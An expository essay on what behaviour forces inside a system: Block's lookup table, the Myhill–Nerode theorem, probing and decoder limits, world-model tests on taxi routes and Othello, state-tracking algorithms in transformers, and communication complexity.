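# What a System Must Compute Inside, Inferred from What It Must Do

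## What behaviour can force on the inside of a system

Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so watching what a system does usually reveals little about how it works. But some tasks require any system that performs them to keep particular information or do particular computations internally. For some of these tasks, we can prove this from a description of the task alone.

A *specification* states what a system must output on which inputs, but leaves open how the system does so. A *necessary-condition argument* is a proof that every system meeting a specification, within stated limits, has a certain internal property. Researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) want such arguments because anyone can test a model's outputs, while studying its internals is slow and uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,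 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, calls the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it the "interpretability gap". A necessary-condition argument addresses this gap by inferring internal properties from required behaviour, and where it works, it also applies to machines that nobody has built yet.

A museum doorkeeper must say at closing time whether the number of visitors that day was odd, and he has no guest book or turnstile counter to consult. On one day two people have come by noon, on another three have, and nobody comes on either afternoon, so the right answers differ. If he were in exactly the same condition at noon on both days, he could give different answers only by chance. To be reliably right on both, he must therefore be in a different condition at noon on each day. The same reasoning applies to any odd count and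 any even count, so he needs at least two internal states, or one bit. An *internal state* is whatever a system carries forward from the input it has read to the output it has yet to give. It could be a thought, a pebble moved from one pocket to the other, or the position of a gear.

The proof assumes that the doorkeeper must be right every day, since someone who tosses a coin can be right half the time without remembering anything. It also depends on where we draw the system's boundary, because a doorkeeper who flips a light switch at each arrival stores his bit in the switch, not in his head. The proof establishes only the minimum he must remember, and he may well remember more, such as every face.

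### The lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher of mind Ned Block, gives what is still the main reason to expect that behaviour can force little more than this on the inside of a system. Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. His target was a version of the Turing Test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart.

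Suppose the test lasts an hour. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party talks sense. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B, C. In a version that needs less storage, the programmers store one reply for each remark the judge might make at each point, so the possible conversations form a tree and each actual conversation follows one path through it. The machine passes the test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The same method works for a test of any fixed length. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*,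 traces the idea to a passing remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956, but credits Block with the first thorough analysis.

A *lookup table* is a system that stores an answer for every possible input and computes nothing else. A lookup table can meet any specification with finitely many inputs, so no such specification can by itself force a system to plan, do arithmetic or simulate anything.

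The table does not undermine the conclusion about the doorkeeper's bit. Block's machine must store the conversation so far, or at least its place in the tree, to find the matching strings, and it distinguishes far more situations than a sensible design would. The table does undermine conclusions about *processing*, because the processing happened earlier, when the programmers wrote the entries. McDermott uses this point against Block. He argues that the table might come from a program that models a human mind, through automatic rewriting that works out every reply in advance. It would then be an "optimized" version of that program, so McDermott concludes that one cannot simply dismiss the idea that the table is intelligent. On both accounts the replies are worked out before the conversation starts, which is possible because a specification fixes the answers but not when they are worked out.

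### Ruling the table out

The usual answer to Block is to add limits. A full table for input strings of *n* symbols from an alphabet of *k* needs *kⁿ* entries, so each symbol added to the input multiplies the table's size by *k*.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque considers a task much simpler than conversation. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A gives the sum of every possible list. It has a chapter for each of the ten billion possible first numbers, a section in each chapter for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. It therefore needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, even though each list fits on one page. A book with only 10²⁰ of the answers would fail on practically every list picked at random. Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures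 for working through the columns from right to left and carrying.

| Task | Entries in a full table |
|---|---|
| 20 yes/no symbols | about 10⁶ |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ |
| 300 yes/no symbols | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Adding twenty ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ |
| An hour's conversation, on Block's own rough estimate | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

For comparison, the observable universe has something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a table could cover given a fixed amount of storage. He estimated that speech carries about 17 bits a second, at five bits a word and 200 words a minute. If the table used the whole universe as storage, with one bit in every Planck volume (a density far beyond any real device), it would cover about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times wider would add about half a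 second. A table stored at a terabit per cubic centimetre in a sphere of one mile's radius would cover less than six seconds.

Block anticipated this objection. He replied that his argument needed only a logically possible machine, and that anyone who adds a condition on resources has conceded his main point, that what goes on inside matters. That reply has force for a theory of what "intelligent" means, but it does not weaken necessary-condition arguments, because they state their limits openly and concern systems that somebody might actually build.

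In a stronger reply, Block imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so works out what you would type. Its size need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, yet he judges that it isn't intelligent either. So a limit on size rules out the table but not every odd mechanism. Levesque is more optimistic about addition. He argues that once memory is too small to store the answers, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, operate on the pieces and recombine them, and that any general procedure that does this *is* addition, however bizarre. That is plausible, but it is closer to a challenge than a proof, which would have to cover every compact procedure, including those nobody has thought of.

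Proofs of that kind are hard to get. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that a finite table could hold any bounded conversation, so anyone who thinks machines cannot pass the Turing Test has to argue about whether the resources needed grow polynomially with the length of the test (like *n²*) or exponentially (like *2ⁿ*). He also reports a popular reply to sceptics about machine understanding, that a *compact* program that passed would need representations of abstract concepts and capacities for reasoning to be so small. He finds the reply interesting but declines to endorse it. Mathematicians cannot yet prove that even the best-known candidate tasks have no efficient solution, and it remains open whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Many arguments from limited time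 are therefore *conditional results*, theorems that hold only if some unproved assumption is true.

Besides a system's size, one can limit the memory it carries while it reads, the time it takes, and its *depth*, which is the number of steps that must come one after another. Each of these limits rules out different machines.

### Where real networks have their limits

A neural network does a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. The arithmetic uses constants called weights, which training adjusts. The intermediate results are called activations.

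A *recurrent network* reads its input one item at a time and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step it computes a new list from the old one and the next item, *hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)*, so *hₜ* must hold everything from the past that the network will use later. This is almost exactly the doorkeeper's situation. With *d* numbers of *p* bits each, the network has at most *2^(dp)* internal states, whatever the length of the input. Barez and colleagues recount that in the mid-2010s, researchers inspecting such networks by hand found single neurons that tracked open quotation marks, brackets and the length of the current line, though nobody had trained the networks to represent these.

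A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, handles the past differently. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position its own list of numbers, or vector, whose length is the model's *width*. The vectors pass through a fixed stack of *layers*. In each layer, an *attention* step computes, for every position, a weight for itself and each earlier position, then adds the weighted average of what those positions hold to its vector. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token. Memory grows with the text because every position keeps its vectors, but the number of consecutive steps always equals the number of layers, however long the text or hard the problem. *Numerical precision* is the number of bits the machine spends on each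 number, and arguments about capacity prove nothing unless it is limited. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits holds at most 65,536 bits, whereas a single number of unlimited precision could store any finite amount of text.

*Chain of thought* is text that a model writes on the way to an answer, such as intermediate results, partial plans and checks. After producing each token, the model takes it as input and runs through all its layers again, so a thousand tokens of working allow a thousand passes in sequence, where a direct answer allows one. Later passes can attend to the vectors of earlier positions, but what the model computes in its top layer gets back to the bottom layer only through its choice of token, which carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000.

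### Separation, recovery and use

People often say that a system "represents" or "knows" something, but they can mean claims of very different strength. This section gives separate names to three of these claims.

1. *Separation*: two situations must leave the system in different internal states.
2. *Recovery*: a decoder can recover some quantity from the system. A *decoder* is a procedure that takes a system's internal state, or its answers to queries, and returns the quantity.
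3. *Use*: the system uses that quantity to produce its output.

The argument about the doorkeeper establishes separation directly. It also establishes recovery in principle. No odd day shares a state with an even day, so someone could list which states go with odd days and which with even days. With very many states, though, that list would be an enormous lookup table, and knowing that a decoder exists would be nearly useless. The argument does not establish use. Suppose the doorkeeper moves a pebble at each arrival and also memorises every visitor's name. An examiner who could read his memory could count the names and recover the right answer. But the doorkeeper answers from the pebble, so forgetting a name would not change his answer.

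In one case, being able to recover information from a system's state does imply that the system uses it. A doorkeeper who can store only one bit has no room for an unused copy, so he must answer from that bit, and flipping it flips his answer. Tight limits rule out lookup tables and also leave less room for unused information.

The standard decoder for neural networks is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a network whose weights they hold fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) sets out the method formally. The original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output *y*, and *f_l(x)* is its activation at layer *l*. The probe *g* is trained to predict a property *z*, such as the tense of the main verb, from *f_l(x)* alone. Many probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a constant, add the results, and compare the total with a threshold.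 If the probe predicts the property accurately on examples it has not seen, the property is available at that layer.

A probe can recover information that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training models on tasks constructed so that a chosen linguistic property made no difference to the right answer. Probes still recovered the property reliably, which the study tentatively attributes to information that was already in the pretrained word vectors and remained after training. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between availability and causal use as well established, and lists things that probes have found in activations beyond what the next-token predictions contain, including syntactic trees and the correct answer to a question that the model answered wrongly.

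A decoder can also be so powerful that it computes the answer itself. Suppose a network stores the number 1591 but not its prime factors. A decoder that can factor numbers will return 43 and 37, and a careless experimenter will report that the network represents those factors. Probing has a milder form of this problem. According to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), a larger probe may "learn the task" itself, so that its accuracy reflects its own training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that comparing the probe with baselines helps, but even a highly accurate probe shows only a correlation between activations and labels.

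Aaronson discusses the extreme case, a philosophical argument that a waterfall can be interpreted as playing chess if its states are labelled suitably. He replies that somebody has to encode the board as a state of the water and read a good move off the result, and any method for doing that would almost certainly solve the chess problem without the waterfall. Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty in defining the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If the translation between two problems may itself take polynomial time, every problem in the class counts as hardest, because the translator can solve the original problem itself. They therefore restrict the translator, for instance to a working memory of about log *n* bits on an input of length *n*. It is sensible to restrict decoders for networks in the same way, so that they are too weak to perform the computation they supposedly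 find.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to get evidence that it uses an internal feature. In *steering*, they add a chosen vector to the model's activations and watch the output. For example, shifting the activations along one direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. A consistent effect is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, although Barez and colleagues warn that a single intervention may disturb several features at once or change the output through an unintended mechanism.

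An over-powerful decoder is a problem for intervention experiments too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a test in which experimenters translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, swap in the value of one variable from another input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. They also obtained a perfect score on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Requiring a linear translation prevents this, but it can miss information because networks may store some things non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the dispute over this requirement. Some neuroscientists think linear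 maps are already too permissive, while others think they are needlessly strict. The paper also notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a plainly non-linear form. Nobody has a principled way to set the limit, so how informative a claim of recovery or use is depends on how the decoder was restricted.

### Required and selected for

Everything so far concerns what a system *must* have if it meets a specification. A related question is what a system will *probably* have, given the process that produced it. In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme on this question within agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that studies mathematically what agents are. His term *selection theorem* means a result about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition will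 favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth defines a kind of agent by its type signature: the agent's components, such as goals or a world model, the data structures that represent them, and how they connect with one another and with the world.

*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to the programme, illustrates the idea with two floor-cleaning robots. Robot A's preferences change with the state of the room. It prefers a polished floor before polishing and an unpolished one afterwards, so it spends the day applying and removing polish. It also treats its camera image as the room itself, so a photograph held in front of the lens fools it. Robot B has stable preferences and remembers where it is. A builder who keeps whichever prototype cleans better will end up with robots like B, without deciding to install memory or consistent goals.

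Selection can produce properties that a task does not logically require, and it can fail to produce properties that the task does require. Suppose the museum dismisses any doorkeeper at his first wrong answer. A doorkeeper who guesses survives each evening with probability one half, so after ten evenings about one guesser in a thousand still has the job. A guesser with a perfect record is therefore logically possible, but an inspector is unlikely to meet one. If selection also penalises memory use, the doorkeeper with the pebble will outlast the one who learns names, though both always answer correctly. A property that perfect performance requires may also be missing from every system that training produces, because none of them performs perfectly.

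The best-known selection theorems are the coherence theorems, which describe when an agent's choices look like maximising a utility function. Others concern world models. *Understanding Selection Theorems* says that the assumptions are often too narrow for real agents; the coherence theorems, for example, assume a measurable resource that all the agents compete for. It also lists whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture as an open question. The answer is no without limits, since Block's table is a counterexample, but with limits or selection it could be yes for most of the agents that a process produces. It is unlikely to be yes for all of them, because a search that rewards only performance could still find an unusual design that performs well without agent-like architecture.

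## Recognizing strings: the distinctions a machine must keep

The museum doorkeeper needed one bit because some pairs of mornings had to end in different answers. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, extends this reasoning to every task where a machine reads a string of symbols and then answers yes or no. It gives the exact number of internal states the task requires.

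Computer scientists call the set of strings that should get a yes a *language*. The machine in the theorem is a *finite automaton*, which has finitely many states and always starts in the same one. It reads the string once, from left to right, and at each symbol it moves to a new state determined entirely by the old state and the symbol. Its state at the end of the string determines the answer. A recurrent network whose numbers have fixed precision fits this description, whatever its weights.

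### The theorem and its proof

Let *x* and *y* be two prefixes, meaning strings that the machine might have read so far. A continuation *z* *distinguishes* them if exactly one of *xz* and *yz* belongs to the language. Two prefixes are *equivalent* if no continuation distinguishes them, and this equivalence divides all prefixes into classes. The theorem states that a finite automaton can recognise the language if and only if there are finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton has exactly one state per class.

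Suppose an automaton is in the same state after reading *x* as after reading *y*. If it then reads *z*, it ends in the same state in both cases, so it gives the same answer to *xz* and *yz*. If *z* distinguishes the two prefixes, one of those answers is wrong. A correct automaton must therefore be in different states after distinguishable prefixes, so it needs at least *N* states for a language with *N* classes.

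To see that *N* states are enough, use the classes themselves as states. From the class of *x*, the symbol *a* leads to the class of *xa*. This rule never conflicts with itself: if some *z* distinguished *xa* from *ya*, then *az* would already have distinguished *x* from *y*. The machine answers yes when it ends in a class whose members belong to the language. (Either all members of a class belong or none do, since otherwise the empty continuation would distinguish them.)

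Some languages have infinitely many classes. One example is the language of strings made of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. Three *b*'s correctly complete *aaa* but not *aa* or *aaaa*, so each number of *a*'s needs its own state, and no finite machine can recognize these strings at every length.

The proof also applies to every larger machine that answers correctly. All the prefixes that lead to a given state must be equivalent, so each reachable state belongs to a single class, and a table of states and their classes is a decoder. If a state decodes to class *C* and the machine then reads the symbol *a*, the new state decodes to the class that *C* leads to on *a*. A correct machine may divide the classes more finely, as the doorkeeper does when he memorises faces, but it cannot merge two of them. Merging the reachable states in each class gives back the minimal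 automaton. Any machine that gives the right yes-or-no answers must therefore carry a decodable copy of the task's hidden states and of how they change.

### Three examples

Parity, the doorkeeper's task, has two classes. The empty continuation distinguishes an odd count from an even one, and nothing distinguishes two odd counts.

A second task is to say whether the *k*-th symbol from the end of a string of 0s and 1s is a 1. The machine doesn't know where the string will end, so any of the last *k* symbols could later determine the answer. For example, when *k* = 3, the prefixes 101 and 111 differ in their second symbol. Adding a 0 makes that symbol the third from the end, so the right answer is no for 1010 and yes for 1110. In general, two strings of length *k* that differ at position *i* require different answers after the same *i* − 1 symbols are added to both. All 2*ᵏ* strings of length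 *k* therefore need separate states, and 2*ᵏ* states are enough, because a machine that remembers the last *k* symbols can always answer.

The third example is closer to language. In a string of well-nested brackets of several types, each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, much as an English verb must agree with its subject even when other clauses separate them. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies brackets of *k* types nested at most *m* deep. The depth limit reflects how people speak, since they rarely embed clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep.

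If *m* brackets are open and each is one of *k* types, there are *kᵐ* possible sequences. The closing brackets that correctly finish one sequence are wrong for every other, so the machine needs a separate state for each. A network that carries *d* numbers of *p* bits each has at most 2*ᵈᵖ* states, so *dp* ≥ *m* log₂ *k*. The bound holds for any rule that updates those numbers, including rules that no computer could run. Hewitt and colleagues stated the bound for networks that generate text, which must give every legal next symbol a probability above some threshold and every illegal one a probability below it, but the argument is the same.

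| Task | Classes | Bits required |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | 2 | 1 |
| 20th symbol from the end is a 1 | about 10⁶ | 20 |
| Brackets of 100,000 types, three deep | about 10¹⁵ | about 50 |

We learn little about real networks from a lower bound if they need far more than the minimum. Earlier constructions did need far more. One that gives each state its own unit would use at least 10¹⁵ units for the last row of the table. Hewitt and colleagues designed a network by hand that needs 150. Their network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and erases. It stores the open brackets as a stack, adding an entry at each opening bracket and removing the top one at each closing bracket. In general it uses 3*m*⌈log₂ *k*⌉ − *m* units, so its memory grows with the depth and the number of types as the lower bound requires, up to a constant factor.

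### Guessing, rereading and looking back

The theorem assumes that the machine is deterministic, reads its input once and stores information about that input only in its state. The second example shows how each assumption matters.

A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several possible moves at a step, and it accepts a string if some sequence of choices ends in acceptance. It needs only *k* + 1 states to check whether the *k*-th symbol from the end is a 1, while a deterministic machine needs 2*ᵏ*. The machine stays in its first state until it guesses that some 1 is the *k*-th symbol from the end, then counts symbols starting with that 1. It accepts if the string ends exactly when the count reaches *k*. The proof fails here because different guesses can leave the machine in different states after reading *x*, so there is no single "state after *x*".

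But no physical device can follow only the guesses that will turn out to be right. A real machine that imitates this one has to track every guess that could still be right, and in this example the set of these guesses records exactly which of the last *k* symbols were 1s. There are 2*ᵏ* such sets, so the machine still needs *k* bits of memory.

Rereading the input is a practical way to reduce the number of states a machine needs. A *two-way* automaton can move its reading head in both directions. For the second example, it moves to the end of the string, steps back to the *k*-th symbol from the end and reads it, which takes roughly *k* states. The tape stores the information, as the light switch did for the doorkeeper. A counting argument shows that rereading can't help with every task. There are 2^(2*ⁿ*) ways to divide the strings of *n* bits into accepted and rejected ones, but far fewer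 two-way automata with a modest number of states, so most of these divisions need a number of states exponential in *n*. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results found by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a result on exponential state requirements for two-way automata in its October list.

Attention lets a transformer use the vectors at any earlier position. This can make it vastly smaller than other machines that recognise the same language, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* by constructing such languages.

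The construction starts from strings of blocks that count in binary, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111. At each #, the transformer attends to the nearest earlier # and checks that the counter has gone up by one. For counters of *n* digits, the transformer's size is only polynomial in *n*, but the shortest string it accepts has 2*ⁿ* blocks. The construction then arranges many such runs as the rows of a grid with 2*ⁿ* columns. From each block, the transformer now also attends to the most recent block with the same counter value, which is the neighbour in the previous row. By checking neighbours in both directions, it can verify a complete record of a simple computer counting with a number 2*ⁿ* digits long. That record has at least 2^(2*ⁿ*) rows, so the shortest accepted string is at least that long.

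If a finite automaton accepts any string, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because a longer path would visit some state twice and one could cut out the loop. The smallest automaton for this language therefore has at least 2^(2*ⁿ*) states, so a recurrent network needs at least 2*ⁿ* bits of internal state, or about a billion for *n* = 30.

The proof covers an idealised transformer in which each position copies from the single best-matching position. Real transformers take weighted averages, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave their succinctness as an open question. The same construction implies that it can be hard to learn what such a transformer does by analysing its weights. In the worst case, deciding whether it accepts at least one string takes memory exponential in its size, and so does deciding whether two such transformers recognise the same language.

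The theorem still holds for a transformer that reads from left to right. A prefix can influence later outputs only through the vectors stored at its positions, so if we count all those vectors as the internal state, distinguishable prefixes must leave different states. But a transformer meets this requirement almost trivially, because it stores something about every token and will usually be in a different state after every different prefix. It is more informative to ask whether a transformer treats *equivalent* prefixes alike.

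### From legal turns to a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the theorem into two tests for answering this question, both of which use only a model's outputs. The *compression* test takes two prefixes that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two prefixes that lead to different states and compares the continuations that distinguish them according to the model with those that actually do. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct.

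Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a street graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training string gives an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The valid next steps depend on the current intersection and the destination, so the true automaton has about 21 million states. Identifying one of them takes only about 24 bits, far less than the models could hold. The researchers trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks.

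The models did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. The models did worse on the new tests.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
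|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model can choose a legal turn nearly every time and still score so low, as a simple game invented by Vafa and colleagues shows. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that always gives each column probability one seventh makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, though it holds no information about the board. Two boards can have the same legal continuations for hundreds of moves before some move is legal on one and illegal on the other, so a test of single moves almost never reveals the difference. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model that is right about every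 legal next symbol after *every* prefix has recovered the whole automaton, but a model that is right 99% of the time may have recovered almost none of it.

The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes and added a street to the true map only when a route could not be followed without one. The random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the true map of Manhattan. So the model's mistakes were not just occasional errors in using an accurate map.

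This incoherence affected navigation. When an adversary replaced 1% of the chosen turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the model trained on altered shortest paths completed 64% of its routes, down from 96%. When the adversary replaced 10% of the turns, it completed 4%. The random-walk model was far more robust, completing 74% of its routes even when random legal turns replaced three quarters of its choices.

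Two features of the tests make the lowest scores look worse than they are. First, the compression test samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one prefix, and the pair fails if the model would reject any of them after the other. Second, the tests sample prefixes by random walks and judge the models against the language of all legal drives. Most of these prefixes never appear in the training data of a model trained on shortest paths, and that data gives it good reason to reject legal detours. By the theorem, a task forces only the distinctions that matter to its own language, and the language of shortest paths differs from that of all legal drives. The model trained on random walks gives the fairest test. It separated different states almost perfectly but failed to treat equivalent prefixes as the same for half of the states.

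Training data had the same effect in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic ones. The first scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, the second 0.98 and 1.00. Tournament players avoid most legal moves, so their games give little evidence about what the rules allow. The study also gave seating puzzles to language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution but scored 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often judged a new clue possible after one set and impossible after the other.

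A model might still have learned the right states but use them poorly when generating strings. Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore tested how models generalise when they learn something new in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They randomly labelled each true state 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labelled examples and examined its predictions for other inputs. A model that uses the true states should make the same prediction for inputs in the same state, and its predictions for different states should vary independently.

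For an agent moving along a line of five positions, an LSTM scored 0.78 on the first measure and 0.92 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, though its preferred moves were always legal. On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored about the same as an untrained network on the first measure (0.70 against 0.71) and lower on the second (0.62 against 0.84). The models tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A model fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. In the theorem's terms, the models generalised according to the coarser classes that result from comparing only continuations one symbol long.

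The same study trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems. The task may partly explain this. Newton's force depends on a planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Orbits that differ only in the planet's mass therefore have nearly the same continuations, and a network can predict them well without keeping the mass. The task less easily explains why three of the five laws did not include distance.

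In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this strong evidence that the models learn a model of the board. Their findings are compatible with the earlier results, because a decoder can recover the board from a network that doesn't use it to generalise, just as a probe recovered the intersection from taxi models whose implied map was incoherent.

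### One set of distinctions, several algorithms

Suppose a network does keep every distinction that its task requires. It could still arrive at them in more than one way.

Running an automaton one symbol at a time takes 100 sequential steps for a string of 100 symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can always do it in far fewer layers. Each symbol maps every state to some state, and two of these maps in a row combine into a single map. One layer can therefore combine the first symbol's map with the second's, the third's with the fourth's and so on, and the next layer can combine the results. Each round doubles the number of symbols covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, and for many automata a fixed number is enough. Which automata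 these are is a question of circuit depth.

Some tasks need even fewer layers. For parity, one layer can attend equally to all positions to get the number of 1s, and a small network can then convert this count to odd or even. The count divides the prefixes more finely than the theorem requires, but it still determines parity. Two layers are enough to track an agent on a line with a wall at each end. They find the last time the agent touched a wall and add up the moves since then.

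Liu and colleagues then trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with strings of length 100. The best of 20 training runs passed 99% accuracy on new strings for every finite automaton they tried. The networks saw at most a million training strings, a tiny fraction of the possible strings of that length, so they could not have been using a lookup table. The parity networks lost accuracy when the number of 1s was unusual for the training data, as one would expect if they had learned which counts are odd without learning a general rule. They also failed on longer strings. Neither an LSTM nor transformers trained to write down each intermediate state made these errors.

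The number of states does not determine how hard a task is, either. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares four kinds of task, in which a program's variables keep their first values, take new constant values, increase by some amount, or swap values with one another. All four versions come from the same source problems and have the same numbers of variables and values. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the first two kinds, but on increments and swaps they fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Overwriting a variable makes its earlier history irrelevant, whereas a single misread swap can cause errors in everything that follows. The theorem guarantees nothing about what happens inside a system on inputs the system gets wrong, so it applies to these models only up to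 some length.

Swaps also provide the clearest evidence that one task can produce different algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a series of shuffles of three or five objects and report the arrangement after each. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so every correct model must distinguish 120 classes, which takes about seven bits. The researchers considered four algorithms that a transformer might use and found signs of two. Some models combined neighbouring shuffles in rounds, doubling the number combined each time, much as in the general construction of Liu and colleagues. Others first worked out the *parity* of the arrangement, meaning whether an odd or an even number of two-object swaps produces it. This rules out half of the arrangements, and the models then used a similar doubling procedure to identify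 the correct one among those left.

To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the first shuffle in an input, then restored the original activations for part of the string at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In the doubling models, the length they had to restore grew exponentially with depth. In the parity models, restoring part of the string often produced an answer with the wrong parity. Consistent with these results, a linear probe could decode parity from early layers of the parity models, but in the doubling models it could do so only from the last layer or not at all.

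Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the doubling and parity algorithms. Models from Pythia, a family of open language models, tended to learn doubling if they had been trained on ordinary text and parity if they started from random weights. When Li and colleagues first trained the text-trained Pythia models to predict only parity, those models consistently learned the parity algorithm instead.

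So a task can force a model to make 120 distinctions while chance in training determines how it computes them. Limits on size therefore narrow down the procedure less than Levesque hoped when he argued that any compact general procedure for adding numbers is addition. They rule out the lookup table but leave several compact algorithms, which behave differently outside the training range. The doubling models generally stayed accurate on longer strings than the parity models, which continued to output the right parity for a while after they could no longer track the arrangement.

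## Splitting the input: how much information must pass through a model

A recurrent network passes all its information about earlier input through its state at each step. A transformer passes this information in many separate pieces, because any position can attend to any earlier one. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, applies to both. It studies how many bits two people must exchange to find an answer when each holds part of the input. That number sets a minimum for the memory, width or precision of any network that does the same task.

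### Alice, Bob and the bits they exchange

Andrew Yao introduced the model in 1979. Alice holds a string *x*, Bob holds a string *y*, and they want to compute a function *f(x, y)* that both know. They agree in advance on a protocol, which fixes who sends the next bit and how that bit depends on the sender's string and the messages so far. Only the bits they send count, so they may compute for as long as they like and consult lookup tables of any size. The bounds on how many bits they must send therefore hold even with such tables, and don't rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

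In the *Equality* problem, Alice and Bob each hold *n* bits and must decide whether their strings are identical. The transcript is the full record of their messages. Suppose the transcript is the same when both hold *x* as when both hold a different string *y*. If Alice holds *x* and Bob holds *y*, Alice starts as she did when both held *x*. Bob receives the same message as when both held *y*, so he replies as he did then, and the rest of the exchange also follows the same transcript. They therefore wrongly conclude that the strings are equal. To avoid this error, each of the 2*ⁿ* strings needs its own transcript, and a protocol that always sends fewer than *n* bits cannot produce that many.

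In the *Index* problem, Alice holds *n* bits and Bob holds a position *i*. Only Alice may send, and Bob must output her *i*-th bit. If she sends fewer than *n* bits, two of her possible strings produce the same message. Those strings differ at some position, and if Bob holds that position he will be wrong about one of them. So Alice must send *n* bits even though Bob needs only one, because she doesn't know which.

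Both problems cost *n* bits, but they respond very differently to a change in the rules.

| Task, with strings of a million bits | Bits |
|---|---|
| Equality, never wrong | at least 1,000,000 |
| Equality, wrong less than once in 40,000 times | 80 are enough |
| Index, only Alice sends, never wrong | at least 1,000,000 |
| Index, only Alice sends, wrong 10% of the time | at least 531,000 |
| Index, Bob sends first | 21 are enough |

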